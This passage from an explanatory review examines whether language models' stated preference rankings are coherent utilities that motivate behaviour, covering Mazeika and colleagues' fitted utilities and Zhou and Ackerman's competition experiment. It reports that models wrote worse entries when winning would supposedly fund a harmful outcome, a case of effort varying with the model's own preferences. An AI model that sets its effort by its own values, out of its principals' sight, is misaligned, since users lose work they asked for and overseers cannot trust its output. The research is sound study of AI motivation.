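If promotion has a utility of 1 and burnout a utility of 0, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 and not working for the promotion 0.2. The researchers chose the values of the final states that best fitted the model's utilities for all four states, then measured the remaining misfit. More capable models tended to have a smaller misfit (the correlation between the two was −0.556).

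The researchers then repeated the calculation with unrealistic probabilities, under which hard work makes promotion less likely. The fit no longer improved with capability (correlation 0.134), and they report much larger misfits. The axes of the two plots cover similar ranges, 0.1 to 0.6 for realistic probabilities and 0.15 to 0.5 for unrealistic ones, so the contrast probably comes mainly from the more capable models, whose utilities fit the realistic probabilities better than the unrealistic ones.

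This comparison is more informative than the election example because it changes the probabilities while keeping the same states. But a model might rate hard work highly because it approves of hard work. If it therefore put promotion at 1, hard work at 0.7, not working for the promotion at 0.2 and burnout at 0, it would fit the equations perfectly without considering what each starting state leads to. We could check this by adding that Bob's employer chooses whom to promote by drawing names from a hat. A model that cares about hard work only as a means to promotion should then value the two starting states equally.

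### Acting on the ranking

To test whether models act on the preferences they state between options, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. They compared each answer with the model's fitted utilities for the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and the rate rose with MMLU scores (correlation 0.873). How impressive this is depends on the number of options, since a model guessing at random among ten would pick the highest-utility one 10% of the time.

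Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of open questions. After it was trained to reproduce the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it named its highest-utility option in open questions fell to 30.0%. The link between its ranking and its free answers therefore weakened somewhat but didn't disappear.

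These questions show that a ranking carries over from one kind of answer to another. They don't test whether a model maximises expected utility, because saving a painting in the example involves no uncertainty and naming it takes no effort.

Zhou and Ackerman made a preferred outcome depend on how well a model works. They asked seven models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the texts written under the two versions without knowing which was which.

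If the models maximise expected utility and extra effort lowers their utility, they should work harder for the prizes they prefer. Suppose effort raises the chance of winning by 0.1 but lowers utility by 0.05. For a prize worth 1 unit of utility, the higher chance of winning adds 0.1 to expected utility, which is more than the effort takes away. For a prize worth 0.2, it adds only 0.02, so the effort isn't worthwhile.

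Excluding ties, the texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable improvement. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to measure the effect of three other changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
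| Instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome if the entry wins | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The judges could therefore detect differences in quality, and the models could produce them. The effort instruction made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average and their proposed remedies more concrete. Preferred outcomes had no such effects. Larger gaps in utility between the two prizes didn't help either, and on the essay task the result was also null when the models could reason before writing. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to that of a plain request to try hard.

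Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking isn't evidence that the preferences in it motivate a model. But a model's beliefs could also explain why it doesn't work harder for a prize it ranks highly. The expected benefit of effort is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, so it is close to zero if the model doubts that the competition is real or that its effort will affect the result. The ranking could then still matter in situations where the model believes its effort matters. The models did worse work when a win would supposedly fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a model could react to the mention of such causes without believing that its entry might win.

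Another difficulty is that an agent that doesn't mind working harder should do its best for any prize it prefers to nothing, however small. In three of the four domains, even a low-ranked outcome meant saving lives, so both versions could call for full effort. The 76.8% is evidence against this explanation, because models that were already doing their best shouldn't improve when someone tells them to. A defender would have to say that the models learned from the instruction what kind of text would do well in the competition, for example a longer one.

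How well a model's rankings predict its behaviour also seems to depend on the behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice and refusing a request are choices between options, much like those that produced the rankings, whereas writing a better essay is not. A utility function fitted to a model's answers may therefore predict its recommendations reasonably well but be a poor guide to how well it will work for a given result.
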